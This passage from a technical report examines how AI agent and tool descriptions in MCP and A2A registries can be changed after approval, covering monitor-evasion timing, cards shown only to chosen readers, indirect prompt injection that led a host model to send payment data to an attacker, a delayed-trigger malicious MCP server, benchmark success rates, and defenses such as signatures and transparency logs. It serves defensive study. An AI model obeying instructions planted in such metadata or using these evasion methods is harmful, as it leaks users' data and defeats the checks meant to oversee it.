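Any of these steps can fail. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* advises users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". A marketplace that copies only new versions will miss a withdrawal, because a withdrawal changes the status of an existing version. Discussion of the registry's code on GitCode suggests that filtering for recently updated entries also returns deleted ones, which should help marketplaces that use the filter. But the marketplace still has to act on the status, and removing a listing doesn't by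 itself disconnect the hosts that found the server there.

Security ratings can become outdated in the same way. A marketplace may add its own information to a copied entry, such as the date of its last scan and the number of vulnerabilities found. If another marketplace copies the rating without the date, its customers can't tell whether the scan came before the latest change.

According to the discovery guide, an A2A registry may answer a host's query with Agent Cards or with references to them. If the registry returns a stored card, the host receives text that the registry has had a chance to examine. If it returns a reference, the host downloads the card from the provider, which may have changed it since the registry's review.

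Some proposed designs treat withdrawals separately from ordinary updates. *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes directories that copy agent metadata periodically, under a central authority that broadcasts a warning when a whole registry becomes malicious or compromised, so a directory would not have to wait for its next scheduled copy to find out. *OpenAgenet* (2026) allows a client to display an old copy while it waits for new data, but describes old copies as unsuitable for deciding whether an agent is suspended or for making high-risk calls. A host could make the same distinction today by reading descriptions from its cache but checking an agent's current status before sending it payment details.

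### The race between a host and a monitor

A customer or marketplace may run a separate monitor that fetches the card at intervals and sends an alert if it has changed. How well this works depends on how often the monitor checks and how long the malicious card stays up.

In this example, which uses invented figures, a host refetches the booking agent's card every 5 minutes, and a monitor fetches it every 24 hours. At a random time, the provider replaces the honest card with a malicious one, then restores the honest card an hour later. The host fetches the malicious card 12 times during that hour. The monitor fetches it only if its daily fetch falls within the hour, which has a probability of 1/24, or about 4%.

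In general, if a card is available for a duration *d* and a reader fetches it at a regular interval *T*, the probability that the reader receives it is

**min(1, *d* / *T*)**

The reader's first fetch after the change is equally likely to come at any point in the next interval *T*. It returns the malicious card only if it happens before *d* has passed. If *d* is at least as long as *T*, at least one fetch must return the malicious card.

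A permanent change reaches every reader after an average delay of *T*/2. The average is 2.5 minutes for the host and 12 hours for the monitor, so on average the host would use the malicious card for almost 12 hours before the monitor received it.

| How long the malicious card is up | Host, every 5 minutes | Monitor, every hour | Monitor, every 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 40% | 3.3% | 0.14% |
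| 1 hour | 100% | 100% | 4.2% |
| 12 hours | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Permanently (average delay) | 2.5 minutes | 30 minutes | 12 hours |

Hourly monitoring is realistic, since PolicyLayer, which runs a catalogue of MCP servers, says it contacts live remote servers every hour. As the table shows, hourly checks are a large improvement on daily ones but still catch very few two-minute changes. Even a monitor that polls as often as the host can miss a change that the host receives, because the two fetch at different moments. If both poll every five minutes with independent timing, the host would receive a two-minute change and the monitor would miss it in 24% of cases (0.4 × 0.6).

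These calculations assume that the attacker picks a time at random, which favours the monitor. The attacker's own server logs each of the monitor's fetches. If the monitor fetches the card at three o'clock every morning, the attacker can serve the malicious card at four, and the monitor's chance of catching it falls to zero. The monitor can restore its chance by fetching at unpredictable times. If it averages one fetch a day and a fetch is equally likely at every moment, it catches a one-hour change with a probability of 1 − e^(−1/24), or about 4.1%, whatever the attacker knows about earlier fetches. However, the average delay in detecting a permanent change rises from 12 hours to 24.

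### Checking the copy that the host will use

The monitor can lose because it examines one copy of the card while the host uses another. Software engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. The host can remove it by checking the exact copy that it is about to admit:

1. The host downloads the new card into separate storage and keeps the approved card in service.
2. It compares the two. If they are identical, it only renews the lifetime of the approved card.
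3. If they differ, it runs further checks or asks the person responsible for the agent.
4. After approval, it puts the stored copy into use without downloading the card again.

In the example, the malicious card would be checked the first time the host fetched it, whether it stayed up for two minutes or a year. With this check in place, the polling interval affects only how soon a legitimate update arrives.

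Developers can easily reintroduce the race in the last step. Suppose the host sends the card's web address to a scanning service, the service downloads its own copy and reports it clean, and the host then admits the copy it downloaded earlier. The two copies may contain different text. The host has to send the scanner the card itself, or at least confirm that both copies have the same fingerprint. A company gateway can run the check once for many hosts, as long as it passes on the copy it checked and the hosts have no other way to fetch the card.

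While a new card is held back for approval, bookings will fail if the provider has closed the old endpoint. An administrator who receives many approval requests may also start approving them without reading them. The check can't detect a change to the program behind the card if the card itself stays the same.

### Different cards for different readers

Polling more often doesn't help if the server shows the malicious text only to chosen customers, as Invariant Labs warned. The malicious card is never available to the monitor, so *d* is zero and the formula gives zero at every polling interval.

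A server can tell its readers apart by the network address a request comes from or the account the caller has logged in with. Under the July 2026 revision of MCP, client software should also identify itself by name and version in every request, according to Model Context Protocol's list of changes. PolicyLayer's hourly checks use no login details, so they would miss a malicious definition that a server shows only to logged-in customers.

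A difference between two copies doesn't prove an attack, because both protocols allow some variation. An MCP server may list different tools depending on what the caller has permission to use, though the list must not vary from one connection to another. An A2A agent may offer callers who log in an *extended card* with skills that the public card leaves out. The A2A specification recommends that the host then replace the public card with the extended one for the rest of the session. Reviewers who read only the public card would not have seen the text that the customer's model receives. Registries may also return different cards to different clients.

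A monitor can reduce this problem by using an account and network address like an ordinary customer's, but it still won't receive a card that the server reserves for one company. Detecting that card requires checking the copy in the company's host. If hosts report the fingerprints of the cards they receive, a marketplace can compare customers with the same level of access and investigate any differences. A transparency log, which is a public record of published versions, would let outsiders make a similar comparison.

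## How a changed description redirects the agent that reads it

Once a changed card reaches the host, it affects users through the language model that plans their tasks. That model receives the stored cards in the same prompt as the developer's instructions and the user's request. Developers can mark where each part begins and ends, but the model still processes the whole prompt as one sequence of text and must infer from wording and position which parts to follow. The model may therefore follow an instruction in a card as though it came from the developer or the user. Security researchers call this *indirect prompt injection* because the attacker hides the instruction in material that the model reads while doing someone else's task.

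A developer can't fix this by telling the model to ignore every instruction in a card, because useful cards contain instructions. An honest description of the hotel-booking agent might state that it handles only European cities and needs the arrival date first, and the host should act on both points. An attacker can use the same text field to request something the user would refuse, so the model has to judge whether each request is reasonable for a booking agent to make.

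The host's design affects how hard that judgement is. *One Agent to Rule Them All*, a talk about attacks on A2A systems, traces the weakness to hosts that insert a card's text into the delegating agent's own instructions. Putting cards in a separate section labelled as untrusted probably helps, but the model still reads them. The A2A specification leaves the matter to developers. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues point out that it has no binding guidance on judging whether a card is trustworthy, beyond checking its format.

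Malicious instructions in a tool's metadata are known as *tool poisoning*. Waxell, a company that sells security software, writes in *MCP Rug Pull Attack* that a malicious email usually affects the one conversation in which an agent reads it, whereas a poisoned tool definition affects every session that loads it.

### Keysight's hotel-booking experiment

In March 2026 Keysight published an experiment that traced one poisoned card through its hotel-booking system, from download to data theft. The hotel agent's description already contained malicious instructions when the host fetched it during routine synchronisation. The instructions had no effect until a user asked for a room and the host prompted its model to plan the booking.

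The model returned a plan with an extra first step, in which the host would send all the booking details, including the payment card, to a web address in the poisoned description. The host had an approved general tool for sending data over the web, so the step was a valid use of that tool, and the host's software carried out the plan as written. The attacker's server received the data. The host then passed the booking to the hotel agent as normal, so a user who received a confirmation would have had little reason to suspect anything.

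Keysight showed that a description alone can lead a host to use its own tools against its user. Keysight reports no number of trials or success rate, so the experiment does not show how often this happens, and its text does not name the model. The host was also badly exposed because its model could send data to any web address. Limits on outgoing connections could have stopped the extra transmission even if the model had attempted it.

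Keysight has a commercial interest in the attack. It sells CyPerf, a product that tests network defences, and announces simulations of Agent Card poisoning for CyPerf in the same article. Customers can run the simulations with a model of their choice, so they can at least test Keysight's result on their own systems.

The hotel example may also understate the danger. A malicious operator of the booking agent would have gained little from the extra transmission, since it would have received the booking details anyway. The transmission would be more useful to an intruder who could edit the card but did not control the agent's server. And because the host put every stored card into the prompt, the poisoned text could also affect requests meant for other agents. For instance, the prompt would include the hotel agent's description even when an employee asked a payroll agent about a salary, though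 Keysight did not test that case.

### Wrong agents, wrong destinations and misused tools

A provider can win work that should have gone to a competitor by overstating its agent's abilities in its description. LevelBlue's *Agent in the Middle* describes an intruder who takes over one agent and exaggerates the abilities listed in its card. The host should then pick that agent for every task and send it the user's data. The agent can also return false results, which the host or user may act on. Because the card only has to be persuasive and needs no hidden command, it is hard to distinguish from ordinary sales copy.

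Choosing the wrong agent can start a longer attack. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that a malicious document offers only one chance to trick an agent, while a rogue agent can hold a conversation, adjust its strategy and build trust.

The host may also choose the right agent but send data to the wrong place. A changed endpoint causes this without misleading the model. Descriptive text can cause a similar leak by leading the model to include personal details that the task does not need.

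Deshmukh, Rajurkar and Mamidwar tested this kind of redirection in a 2026 conference paper on Agent Card poisoning. According to Guirao Aguilera and colleagues, the three researchers showed in a controlled testbed that manipulated cards can redirect hosts to endpoints an attacker controls, and they also evaluated ways to detect such cards. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues give no success rates and do not say whether the hosts had approved an earlier, honest card.

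An attacker can do harm even if the host never calls the altered agent, as in Invariant Labs' WhatsApp demonstration. In Keysight's experiment, the model misused the host's own web tool before the host called the hotel agent. An administrator who investigates a suspicious agent by reading the log of calls to it may therefore find nothing wrong. The possible damage depends on what the host's other tools can reach, so a poisoned fact-of-the-day tool can be as dangerous as a poisoned payment agent.

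Criminals have already used this kind of change. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) reports that Pillar Security found an active campaign in August 2026 to spread a malicious MCP server. The attackers proposed adding it to other people's software projects on GitHub. The server, named productivity-suite, offered text formatting and summaries and at first looked harmless. After a connected client made three tool calls, the server began returning different metadata, which directed the agent to look for SSH keys, cloud credentials, the user's command history and other sensitive files. Formatting text requires none of these, but a coding agent often has tools that can read them.

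The three-call delay makes the change easy to miss. A reviewer who tried the server once or twice would have seen only the harmless text. A monitor that fetched the tool list every hour but never called a tool would not have triggered the change.

### How often models choose the altered version

*MCPTox* (Wang and colleagues, August 2025) was an early large test of tool poisoning, covering 20 AI agents with attacks built on 45 live MCP servers. Its models are now more than a year old, so later experiments are a better guide to current systems. Most of these measure whether an agent chooses the attacker's version of a tool over another version.

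Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026) isolated the effect of the description in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*. They took 100 popular skills from ClawHub, a public registry, and made four copies of each. Every copy worked exactly like the original but had one extra sentence in its description. The sentence exaggerated the skill's abilities, urged the agent to use it, claimed that it was actively maintained, or claimed that it was trustworthy. An agent given a user's task then had to choose between the original and one copy.

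With five tasks per skill, this gave 2,000 trials for each of four models, including GPT-5 and Gemma 4. The agents chose the altered copy 77.6% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected by chance. All four models chose the altered copy more often than not, and exaggerated claims about abilities and direct urging had the strongest effect.

This shows that one unsupported sentence can make an agent choose one skill over another that does the same job, but not that it would make the agent choose it over a better skill. The added sentence was the only difference the agent had to go on, and preferring a skill described as well maintained is a sensible way to break a tie. The problem is that the agent accepted the claim without evidence. Choosing the copy did no harm in itself, because its code and files were the same as the original's.

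An agent can only choose a skill that its search returns, so Saha and colleagues also tested search rankings. They added a string of text, about 1% of a typical file's length, to make a skill match a given query more closely. When they tuned the text against the same OpenAI search model that ranked the results, 80% of the altered skills reached the top ten and 56% the top three.

Each skill competed only with the 20 leading skills in its category, so about half would have reached the top ten by chance, and about 15% the top three. This makes the top-three figure stronger evidence than the top-ten figure. Text tuned on a different search model put only 50% to 62% of skills in the top ten, so an attacker who can't test against the registry's own search may gain little.

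*MetaCascade* (Wen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested search and selection together. The researchers copied existing skills, rewrote only the metadata and placed the copies among the other skills in a repository. An attack counted as successful only if the agent's search returned the altered skill and the agent then chose it. They refined each description by repeatedly testing it against rival descriptions, then evaluated it on tasks they had not used for tuning.

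The attack succeeded in 74% of cases across four repositories and two agent programs, Hermes and OpenClaw. The best earlier method reached 39% in the same tests. With defences in place, the attack still succeeded in 63% of cases on average. As in the study by Saha and colleagues, success meant that the agent chose the skill, and the researchers did not measure any harm afterwards.

The gap between 39% and 74% suggests that careful tuning matters a great deal. This is a particular concern for changes after approval, because a listed provider can edit its description repeatedly and see from its own traffic which wording brings in more work, just as an honest company tests its advertising.

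### Lookalike cards and hidden functions

Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested A2A directly in *A2ASecBench*. They built a host and three remote agents from the A2A project's official samples and adapted the system to travel, healthcare and finance. Two of their six attacks concerned how agents are admitted.

In the first, which they call *AgentCard spoofing*, a model had to identify one genuine card among ten slightly altered copies. It failed in about 82% of trials, averaged over several models that included GPT-4o, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Picking one of the eleven cards at random would fail about 91% of the time, so the models found the genuine card about twice as often as chance would predict, 18% against 9%.

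The test is also harder than most real choices, because the attacker supplied ten of the eleven candidates. With a single lookalike, random guessing would be right half the time. The result is good evidence that models are poor at recognising a genuine card from its text, but weaker evidence of how often a host in a properly run marketplace would pick an impostor.

The other attack, *capability cloaking*, did not change the card. One agent's card listed only harmless functions, but the program behind it also had a hidden one. The attack counted as successful if the system did not detect the hidden function, and it succeeded every time. A host that only reads cards cannot detect a function missing from them, so this result is unsurprising. The system's scores on ordinary tasks also fell, for example from 0.872 to 0.595 in healthcare, so measuring the quality of the work could have revealed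 a problem.

### From a wrong choice to actual harm

A host that chooses the wrong agent can still avoid harm if a later agent checks the result. In *Agent-Canary-Mas*, Liu, Gai and colleagues (2026) measured the wrong choice and any resulting harm separately. In one of their finance tasks, a coordinating agent must find out whether a batch of payments has been approved. A malicious participant changes its description to get the coordinator to ask it instead of the proper approval service. If the coordinator does so, the attack has succeeded locally. The agent that prepares the payments may then trust the false answer, or check the approval record and hold the batch.

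The researchers ran every task twice, once with an honest participant and once with a malicious one, and kept the goal, tools, roles and starting records the same. They used 325 such pairs for A2A. The attacks covered false messages, wrong routes and the reuse of outdated data as well as misleading descriptions.

With GPT-5.6 Terra, attacks on A2A succeeded locally in 97.6% of completed pairs, and 82.8% of those successes changed the outcome of the task. The rates were 98.0% and 84.9% for attacks on an agent's identity, which include the payment example, and 97.3% and 80.7% for misleading claims about abilities. The other two models, MiniMax-M3 and GLM-5.2, gave similar results on A2A, so the choice among these three would have protected a customer very little.

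Agents later in the task stopped some attacks by rechecking the task's rules, asking for evidence or writing small scripts to verify what they had received. Such checks were sometimes very effective on another protocol, the Agent Network Protocol. When a participant there used false content to claim authority it did not have, 97.3% of attacks on GLM-5.2 succeeded locally, but only 7.1% of those affected the outcome. A high rate of local success is therefore a poor measure of harm unless the task's final outcome is also checked.

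Liu and colleagues used simulated records and payments. The model that ran the agents also judged the less clear-cut outcomes, so its errors as an agent and as a judge may be related. The exact percentages would probably differ at a company with different tools and approval rules. But the experiment used newer models than A2ASecBench and followed each attack to its consequences, so it is the better evidence on whether misleading agents can still change what an A2A system does.

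### Changed later or malicious from the start

Most of these experiments did not involve a rug pull. The table shows when the attacker introduced the malicious element in each one.

| Source | What counted as success | Rate | When the attacker introduced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant Labs' WhatsApp demonstration | The agent sent private messages to the researchers | None reported | **After approval** |
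| Fogel | A real campaign, with no experimental measure | None reported | **After three tool calls** |
| Keysight | The host sent booking data to the attacker | None reported | Before synchronisation |
| Li and colleagues, spoofing | The model failed to identify the genuine card | 82% | From the start |
| Li and colleagues, cloaking | The system did not notice a hidden function | 100% | From the start, in the program only |
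| Saha and colleagues | The agent chose the altered copy over the original | 77.6% | From the start |
| Wen and colleagues | The search returned the altered skill and the agent chose it | 74% | From publication |
| Liu and colleagues, A2A with GPT-5.6 Terra | The attack succeeded locally | 97.6%, of which 82.8% changed the outcome | From the start of each run |

The model probably responds to a malicious description in much the same way whether that text is the provider's first version or its fiftieth. The host builds each prompt from the descriptions it currently holds, so the model can't compare the new version with the old one unless the old one is still in the conversation. The measured rates are therefore reasonable evidence of what can happen once a changed description reaches the prompt, but they don't include the chance that the host rejects or holds back the change before then.

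Timing may matter more in a marketplace that ranks by popularity. Saha and colleagues simulated how ClawHub, which counts downloads in its ranking, would rank an altered skill that started with none. The altered skill beat the unaltered version in 94% of cases at launch but in only 40% an hour later, once download counts had begun to affect the ranking. When they gave the altered skill an average number of downloads, it won in 74% of cases. An approved agent that changes its description keeps the users and ranking it already has, so it avoids the disadvantage of starting with no downloads.

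If a company has approved only one booking agent, rankings hardly matter, because the host has no other agent to choose. The greater risk is that the agent's new description leads the host to misuse its other tools.

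## What signatures and update records prove

A host that downloads a new card for the booking agent can use a *digital signature* to check whether the booking company wrote it. The company keeps a *private key* secret and gives out a matching *public key*. Its software uses the private key to compute a signature over the card, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that text. The check fails if an attacker changes even one character of the card.

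In many rug pulls, the attacker is the provider, whose signature is valid even on a malicious card. Several designs therefore add a record of changes, so customers can find out when a card changed and who authorised the new version.

### How A2A signs a card

A program can write the same JSON card in many ways, because the order of the fields and the spaces between them have no meaning. A signature covers exact characters, so a registry that merely reordered the fields would break it. A2A avoids this by having both sides convert the card to a *canonical form*, a single standard way of writing it. For three of the booking agent's fields, the canonical form looks like this, with the names in alphabetical order and no unnecessary spaces:

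```json
{"description":"Books hotel rooms","name":"Hotel Booking Agent","version":"1.0.0"}
```

Under the A2A Protocol specification, the provider signs a card in four steps:

1. It removes the `signatures` field, which can't cover itself, and certain fields left at their default values.
2. It converts the rest of the card to canonical form.
3. It writes a short header that names the signing algorithm and the key (`kid`). The header may also give a web address (`jku`) where hosts can download the public key.
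4. It signs the header and the card together, then publishes the header and signature in the card's `signatures` field.

To verify the card, the host finds the public key, repeats the first two steps on the copy it received, and checks the signature against the result. Signing does not encrypt the card, so it remains readable.

All of this is optional for providers. The specification recommends, but doesn't require, that hosts verify at least one signature before trusting a card. According to Ghumare, version 0.3 added the `signatures` field and version 1.0 added the exact signing procedure. Ghumare also reports that the official Python and JavaScript toolkits can now sign and verify cards. Developers have to switch these functions on.

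A signature check can fail for innocent reasons. AG2's *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for an agent-building framework, explains that if a server sets a technical option after signing its card, the signature no longer matches. AG2 also shows the same error message for an altered card, an unknown key and a disallowed algorithm, so an administrator can't tell an attack from a configuration mistake without investigating further. Even so, AG2 rightly advises treating every failure as a reason to stop.

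### Who decides which keys to trust

A valid signature proves only that someone with a particular key signed the card. The host still has to know whose key it is. If the host downloads the key from whatever address the card lists, an attacker can pass the check by signing a false card with a new key and listing that key's address.

The specification lets hosts keep their own store of trusted keys but leaves the choice of keys to them. Developers have made different choices:

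- AG2 requires the developer to supply the function that looks up keys, along with a list of acceptable algorithms. Once the developer does so, the host rejects unsigned cards, because an attacker could otherwise defeat the check by deleting the signature.
- *zeph-a2a 0.22.1*, a Rust library, ignores signatures by default. If the operator turns checking on, the library uses only keys that the operator has configured and never the address in the card.
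- JACS's *A2A Interoperability* describes three settings for another library. The default, called "verified", requires a card to carry the library's own provenance extension. Only the "strict" setting requires the signer to be in the host's local trust store.

Ghumare separates verifying a signature, which the host does, from deciding whether to delegate work to the organization behind the key, which someone must still do afterward. A setting called "verified" can blur the two. An administrator could reasonably assume that it checks the signer against a list of approved companies, so administrators have good reason to read the documentation before relying on the name.

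### What a signature catches

The table compares a host that accepts any key a card points to with one that accepts only keys from its own list. Both hosts reject unsigned cards.

| What happens | Host accepts any key the card points to | Host accepts only listed keys |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edits a signed card on its way to the host | **Caught** | **Caught** |
| An attacker substitutes a card signed with an unknown key | Passes | **Caught** |
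| The rightful provider signs a malicious update | Passes | Passes |
| A thief signs a card with the provider's stolen key | Passes | Passes until the host stops trusting the key |
| An attacker presents an old card with a genuine signature | Passes | Passes while the host trusts the key, unless it also checks versions |

A2A already requires encrypted connections in production, which protect a card as it travels from the provider's server to whoever downloads it. Signing adds the most when a card reaches the host through a marketplace, a shared cache or a file on disk. If an intruder edits the booking agent's endpoint in a marketplace's database, the marketplace will still deliver the card over a secure connection, but the provider's signature will no longer match. AG2 therefore verifies cards from registries and disk caches as well as those it downloads directly, and it also checks extended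 cards.

A signature can't block a malicious update by the rightful provider, but it can serve as evidence afterwards. If the customer keeps the signed card, the provider can't plausibly deny that its key signed the text, though it can still claim that someone stole the key.

An intruder who controls an agent's server may be able to get malicious cards signed without stealing the key. AG2 lets a server rewrite its description for each request, which is useful for legitimate customisation, and automatically signs the result. AG2 advises developers to keep the private key in a separate key-management service where they can. This prevents the intruder from copying the key, but the intruder could still request signatures until the provider cuts off the server's access. A provider whose card rarely changes would be safer signing it on a separate machine and uploading the signed file.

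### Key rotation and old cards

Providers replace their keys from time to time, a practice called *key rotation*. During the changeover, the booking company can publish its card with two signatures, one from the old key and one from the new. Hosts that trust either key will still accept the card, because one valid signature is enough.

The same rule creates a risk if the company is replacing its key because the old one was stolen. The thief can publish a card with only the old signature, and any host that still trusts the old key will accept it. Adding a new key doesn't prevent this, so hosts also have to *revoke* (stop accepting) the old one.

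A2A forbids hosts from using expired or revoked keys to verify cards, but its signing rules don't specify how a host should learn that a key has been revoked. A host that downloads keys from the provider can notice when the provider removes one. A host that keeps its own list of trusted keys is better protected against substituted cards, but it may keep trusting a stolen key until an administrator deletes it. As a compromise, a host can approve the address of the provider's key list along with the agent, then refuse any other address. The provider can then revoke keys quickly, but an intruder who takes over its domain may be able to replace both the card and the keys.

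*OpenAgenet* sets out a more explicit procedure for replacing a key. The owner first links the new key to the agent's existing identity, then stops accepting the old key for new operations. Hosts keep the old public key only to verify historical records. If a host can't reach the source of revocation information, it must not assume that a credential is still active. Otherwise, an attacker might keep a revoked credential working by blocking the host's connection to that source.

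An attacker can also reuse an old signed card, which is called a *replay*. Suppose the booking company once ran its service on a rented domain that it has since given up. An attacker can register that domain and use a compromised marketplace to send hosts the old card. The card is unaltered and its signature is genuine, but the endpoint now belongs to the attacker. The header fields that A2A lists include no signing date or expiry date, so hosts cannot tell from the signature that the card is out of date.

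The card's version number is part of the signed text, so a host can record the highest version it has accepted and refuse anything lower. This doesn't protect a new customer, who has no earlier version to compare with. It also doesn't work if the provider changes the endpoint without raising the version number. Dropping the old key after rotation is cruder but protects new customers too, because it invalidates every card that has only the old signature.

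### ETDI's renewed approval

MCP's tool definitions lack a comparable signature. Bhatt and colleagues proposed ETDI to add one and to connect it to the user's approval. The provider signs a definition that contains the tool's name, description, input and output schemas, version number and required permissions. Any change to these requires a new version with a new signature. After the user approves a tool, the host saves the version, the permissions and a fingerprint of the definition, then compares them with what it receives later:

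| What the host receives | What ETDI does |
|---|---|
| A definition with an invalid signature | Rejects it |
| The approved version with the same contents | Accepts it without asking |
| The approved version number with different contents | Records possible tampering and asks the user again |
| A higher version | Asks the user to approve it |
| A lower version | Records a warning and leaves the decision to local policy |

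For the case in the last row, the paper's sample code has a comment about setting a policy for older versions but no code to enforce one. If a developer copied the sample as written, it would accept the older version and save it as the approved one, so a replayed definition would succeed.

ETDI can also tie a tool's permissions to OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for giving an application limited access to an account. Under OAuth, an identity provider issues the application a signed token that lists *scopes*, which are named permissions such as reading a calendar. ETDI would link each token to one version of one tool. A new version that also sent email would need a new scope and the user's approval. The identity provider could also revoke the token if the tool turned malicious.

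ETDI would have interrupted Invariant Labs' WhatsApp demonstration, because the tool's description changed after the user had approved it. The host would have asked for approval again, though the user might still have given it. ETDI would probably not have stopped the developer of postmark-mcp, who added the blind copy without changing the description. Its rules require a new version when a tool's function changes, but a dishonest provider can change the function and leave the signed definition as it was.

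The paper's Daily Wallpaper example has the same difficulty. Bhatt and colleagues suggest adding a fingerprint of the server's *API contract*, the formal description of the requests it accepts and the answers it returns. The fingerprint would reveal a change to the contract, but the wallpaper program can start uploading documents while its contract stays the same. OAuth scopes would help if the documents were in an online account that required a token. They would not stop a program from reading files directly from the user's disk, so the computer would also have to limit which files the program can open.

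Bhatt and colleagues published a working implementation based on MCP's Python toolkit, which shows that developers can build ETDI. They argue from its design that it prevents attacks, but they did not measure how many attacks it stops, how much it slows a host or how carefully users read repeated approval requests. They acknowledge that the requests must not become too burdensome.

### Registries that keep a history

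ETDI leaves each host to remember what its user approved. A registry could instead preserve every version for all its customers.

**Each version in AgentHub has fixed contents.** *AgentHub* (Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a registry that stores each agent's manifest, a detailed machine-readable description, under its own fingerprint. If the booking company edits the manifest, the new text gets a different fingerprint and becomes a separate version. A customer can compute the fingerprint of a downloaded manifest and confirm that it matches the one approved. The registry also logs the time and reason for each status change, and must not offer versions marked "revoked" or "retired".

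The content a manifest links to can change even if the manifest doesn't. The paper's example manifest gives the web address of an A2A Agent Card, and the provider could rewrite that card without altering the manifest. To close this gap, the manifest would have to include the card itself or its fingerprint.

Pautsch and colleagues have tested only how well AgentHub finds suitable agents, using 8 agents and 24 queries. Their best search method ranked the right agent first for 83% of the queries. They planned tests of malicious updates and of how quickly revocations spread but report no results, so AgentHub's security benefits remain unmeasured.

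**OpenAgenet checks who authorised each update.** Its central service, the Root, keeps the current version of each agent's identity record. *OpenAgenet / OAN Yellow Paper* (Xu, 2026) requires whoever controls the current version to authorise the next one. If company A wants to transfer the booking agent to company B, A signs the version that names B as controller, and B signs the versions after that. An attacker can't take over by submitting a new version that names the attacker as controller. The Root also lets only one update to each version become current, so the history can't split into competing branches.

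The Root's proof of publication covers one version and its fingerprints, so an attacker can't attach it to different text. But the controller can still authorise a malicious update, and a sale to a malicious buyer produces the same valid chain as a sale to an honest one. The chain helps customers mainly by making the transfer visible, if their software alerts them to it. Xu acknowledges that customers can't distinguish actions taken with a stolen Root key from legitimate ones. OpenAgenet still lacks full evidence from a live network that its parts follow the rules.

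**AgentFacts are signed credentials that attest to an agent's capabilities and permissions only until the credentials expire.** Pautsch and colleagues describe them as part of the NANDA Index, a decentralised index of agents.

Expiry matters most when a revocation fails to reach a host. Suppose an independent auditor issues the booking agent a credential that lasts 24 hours, and renews it each day. If the auditor finds that the agent has turned malicious and stops renewing, every host that checks the expiry date will reject the credential within 24 hours, even if it receives no warning. The average wait is 12 hours if the discovery comes at a random time. Expiry also limits how long an attacker can replay an old credential.

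A shorter lifetime reduces the wait for a credential to expire, but it makes honest agents more dependent on the auditor's systems, because an outage could leave them without valid credentials. Renewal provides no new evidence if the auditor's software renews credentials without checking the agent again. If the provider issues its own credentials, it can keep renewing them after turning malicious.

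### How a public log exposes different cards

Signing does not stop a provider from showing a malicious card to one customer and an honest one to everyone else, because both signatures will be valid. A *transparency log* can expose the difference. It is a public list whose operator can add entries but can't secretly remove them.

Website security already relies on such logs. A website proves its identity to a browser with a certificate. A system called Certificate Transparency records certificates publicly so that a domain's owner can look for ones issued without permission. *Right to History* (2026) reports that the system now protects billions of certificates.

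The log arranges fingerprints in a *Merkle tree*. With four cards, A, B, C and D, it works like this:

1. The log computes a fingerprint of each card.
2. It combines the fingerprints of A and B into a new fingerprint, AB, and those of C and D into CD.
3. It combines AB and CD into a single fingerprint called the *root*, then signs the root together with the number of entries. The signed result is a *checkpoint*.

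To prove that card C is in the log, the operator sends the host the fingerprints D and AB. The host computes C's fingerprint, combines it with D to get CD, and combines that with AB. If the result matches the signed root, C is in the log. This *inclusion proof* stays short as the log grows. For a log of about a million cards, it needs only 20 fingerprints, or 640 bytes at the usual 32 bytes each. A *consistency proof* uses a similar method to show that a newer checkpoint still contains everything in an older one.

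The dishonest provider now has to choose. If it logs the malicious card, anyone watching the log can find an unexpected second entry for the booking agent. If it keeps the card out of the log, the targeted host will receive no inclusion proof and can refuse the card. For this to work, the readers have to do several things:

- Hosts must refuse cards that lack an inclusion proof.
- Someone must watch the entries for each agent and investigate unexpected ones. The log will record a malicious card as readily as an honest one.
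- Hosts and monitors must compare checkpoints. A dishonest log operator could otherwise show the customer a log with the malicious card and the monitor a log without it.
- Someone must be able to warn customers and withdraw the agent.

Even then, the log may not prevent the first use of a malicious card, because a host that accepts the card as soon as it has a proof may use it before any monitor has read the entry. A company may also not want to publish the private, extended card that it gives to one customer. The log can record just the card's fingerprint, so that outsiders can tell that another version exists but can't read it.

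### Whether any agent registry runs a log

GoDaddy, the domain-name company, operates a log of agents as part of its Agent Name Service (ANS) registry. Its *Why the agent economy needs a digital passport* describes the log as a public, append-only Merkle tree that records each version of an agent. In a press release, GoDaddy invites the public to look up agents verified through the registry and promises permanent records of their registration, renewal and revocation.

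*Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical details. It is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, but it is not a standard, and its expiry date was 15 October 2026. Under the draft, a registration authority checks that an applicant controls a domain, then records the agent's domain and version in the log. The provider may also submit a description based on its Agent Card, and the authority adds the description's fingerprint to the log. Without this optional step, the log can't show that two customers received different text.

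The draft describes a monitor that compares the agent's published description with the logged fingerprint. Like any outside monitor, it can miss a version meant for one customer, so hosts need to check their own copies too. The draft lets a host choose among three levels of verification, and only the highest, "Gold", includes the log. If a host can't reach the log when it needs to, it falls back to weaker checks and records the fallback. An attacker who can block the connection could exploit this, so a host handling payments should probably refuse the call instead.

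ANS also partly addresses the new-owner problem. The authority rechecks control of the domain at every renewal and new version, and its monitor checks for changes to the domain's registered owner. The authority must revoke the old registration if it finds a change of control. The registered-owner check would miss some sales, because a buyer who acquires the whole company may leave the registered owner's name unchanged.

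The same organisation may run both the registration authority and the log. Courtney and colleagues acknowledge that, if compromised, it could forge entries with no independent check. Their main remedy is to publish the log's root on a separate public ledger, where hosts and monitors can compare it with the root they received. A related design document, *Agent Name Service*, describes the version number as a label that the provider declares, with no cryptographic link to the running program. A provider that changes its program without declaring a new version therefore leaves no trace in the log.

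Public blockchains can also provide a shared record. *Towards Multi-Agent Economies* (2025) proposes publishing an Agent Card's fields in a program on a blockchain, so everyone can read the same copy. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes ERC-8004, a related system already in use that represents each agent's identity as a transferable token. The blockchain can show when the token changes hands, but the token points to a separate registration file. If that file is at an ordinary web address, its owner can still change it or show different readers different versions. ERC-8004 also defines a registry for independent checks of agents' work, but the study found no live deployment of that registry on the blockchains it examined.

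## Comparing a new definition with the approved one

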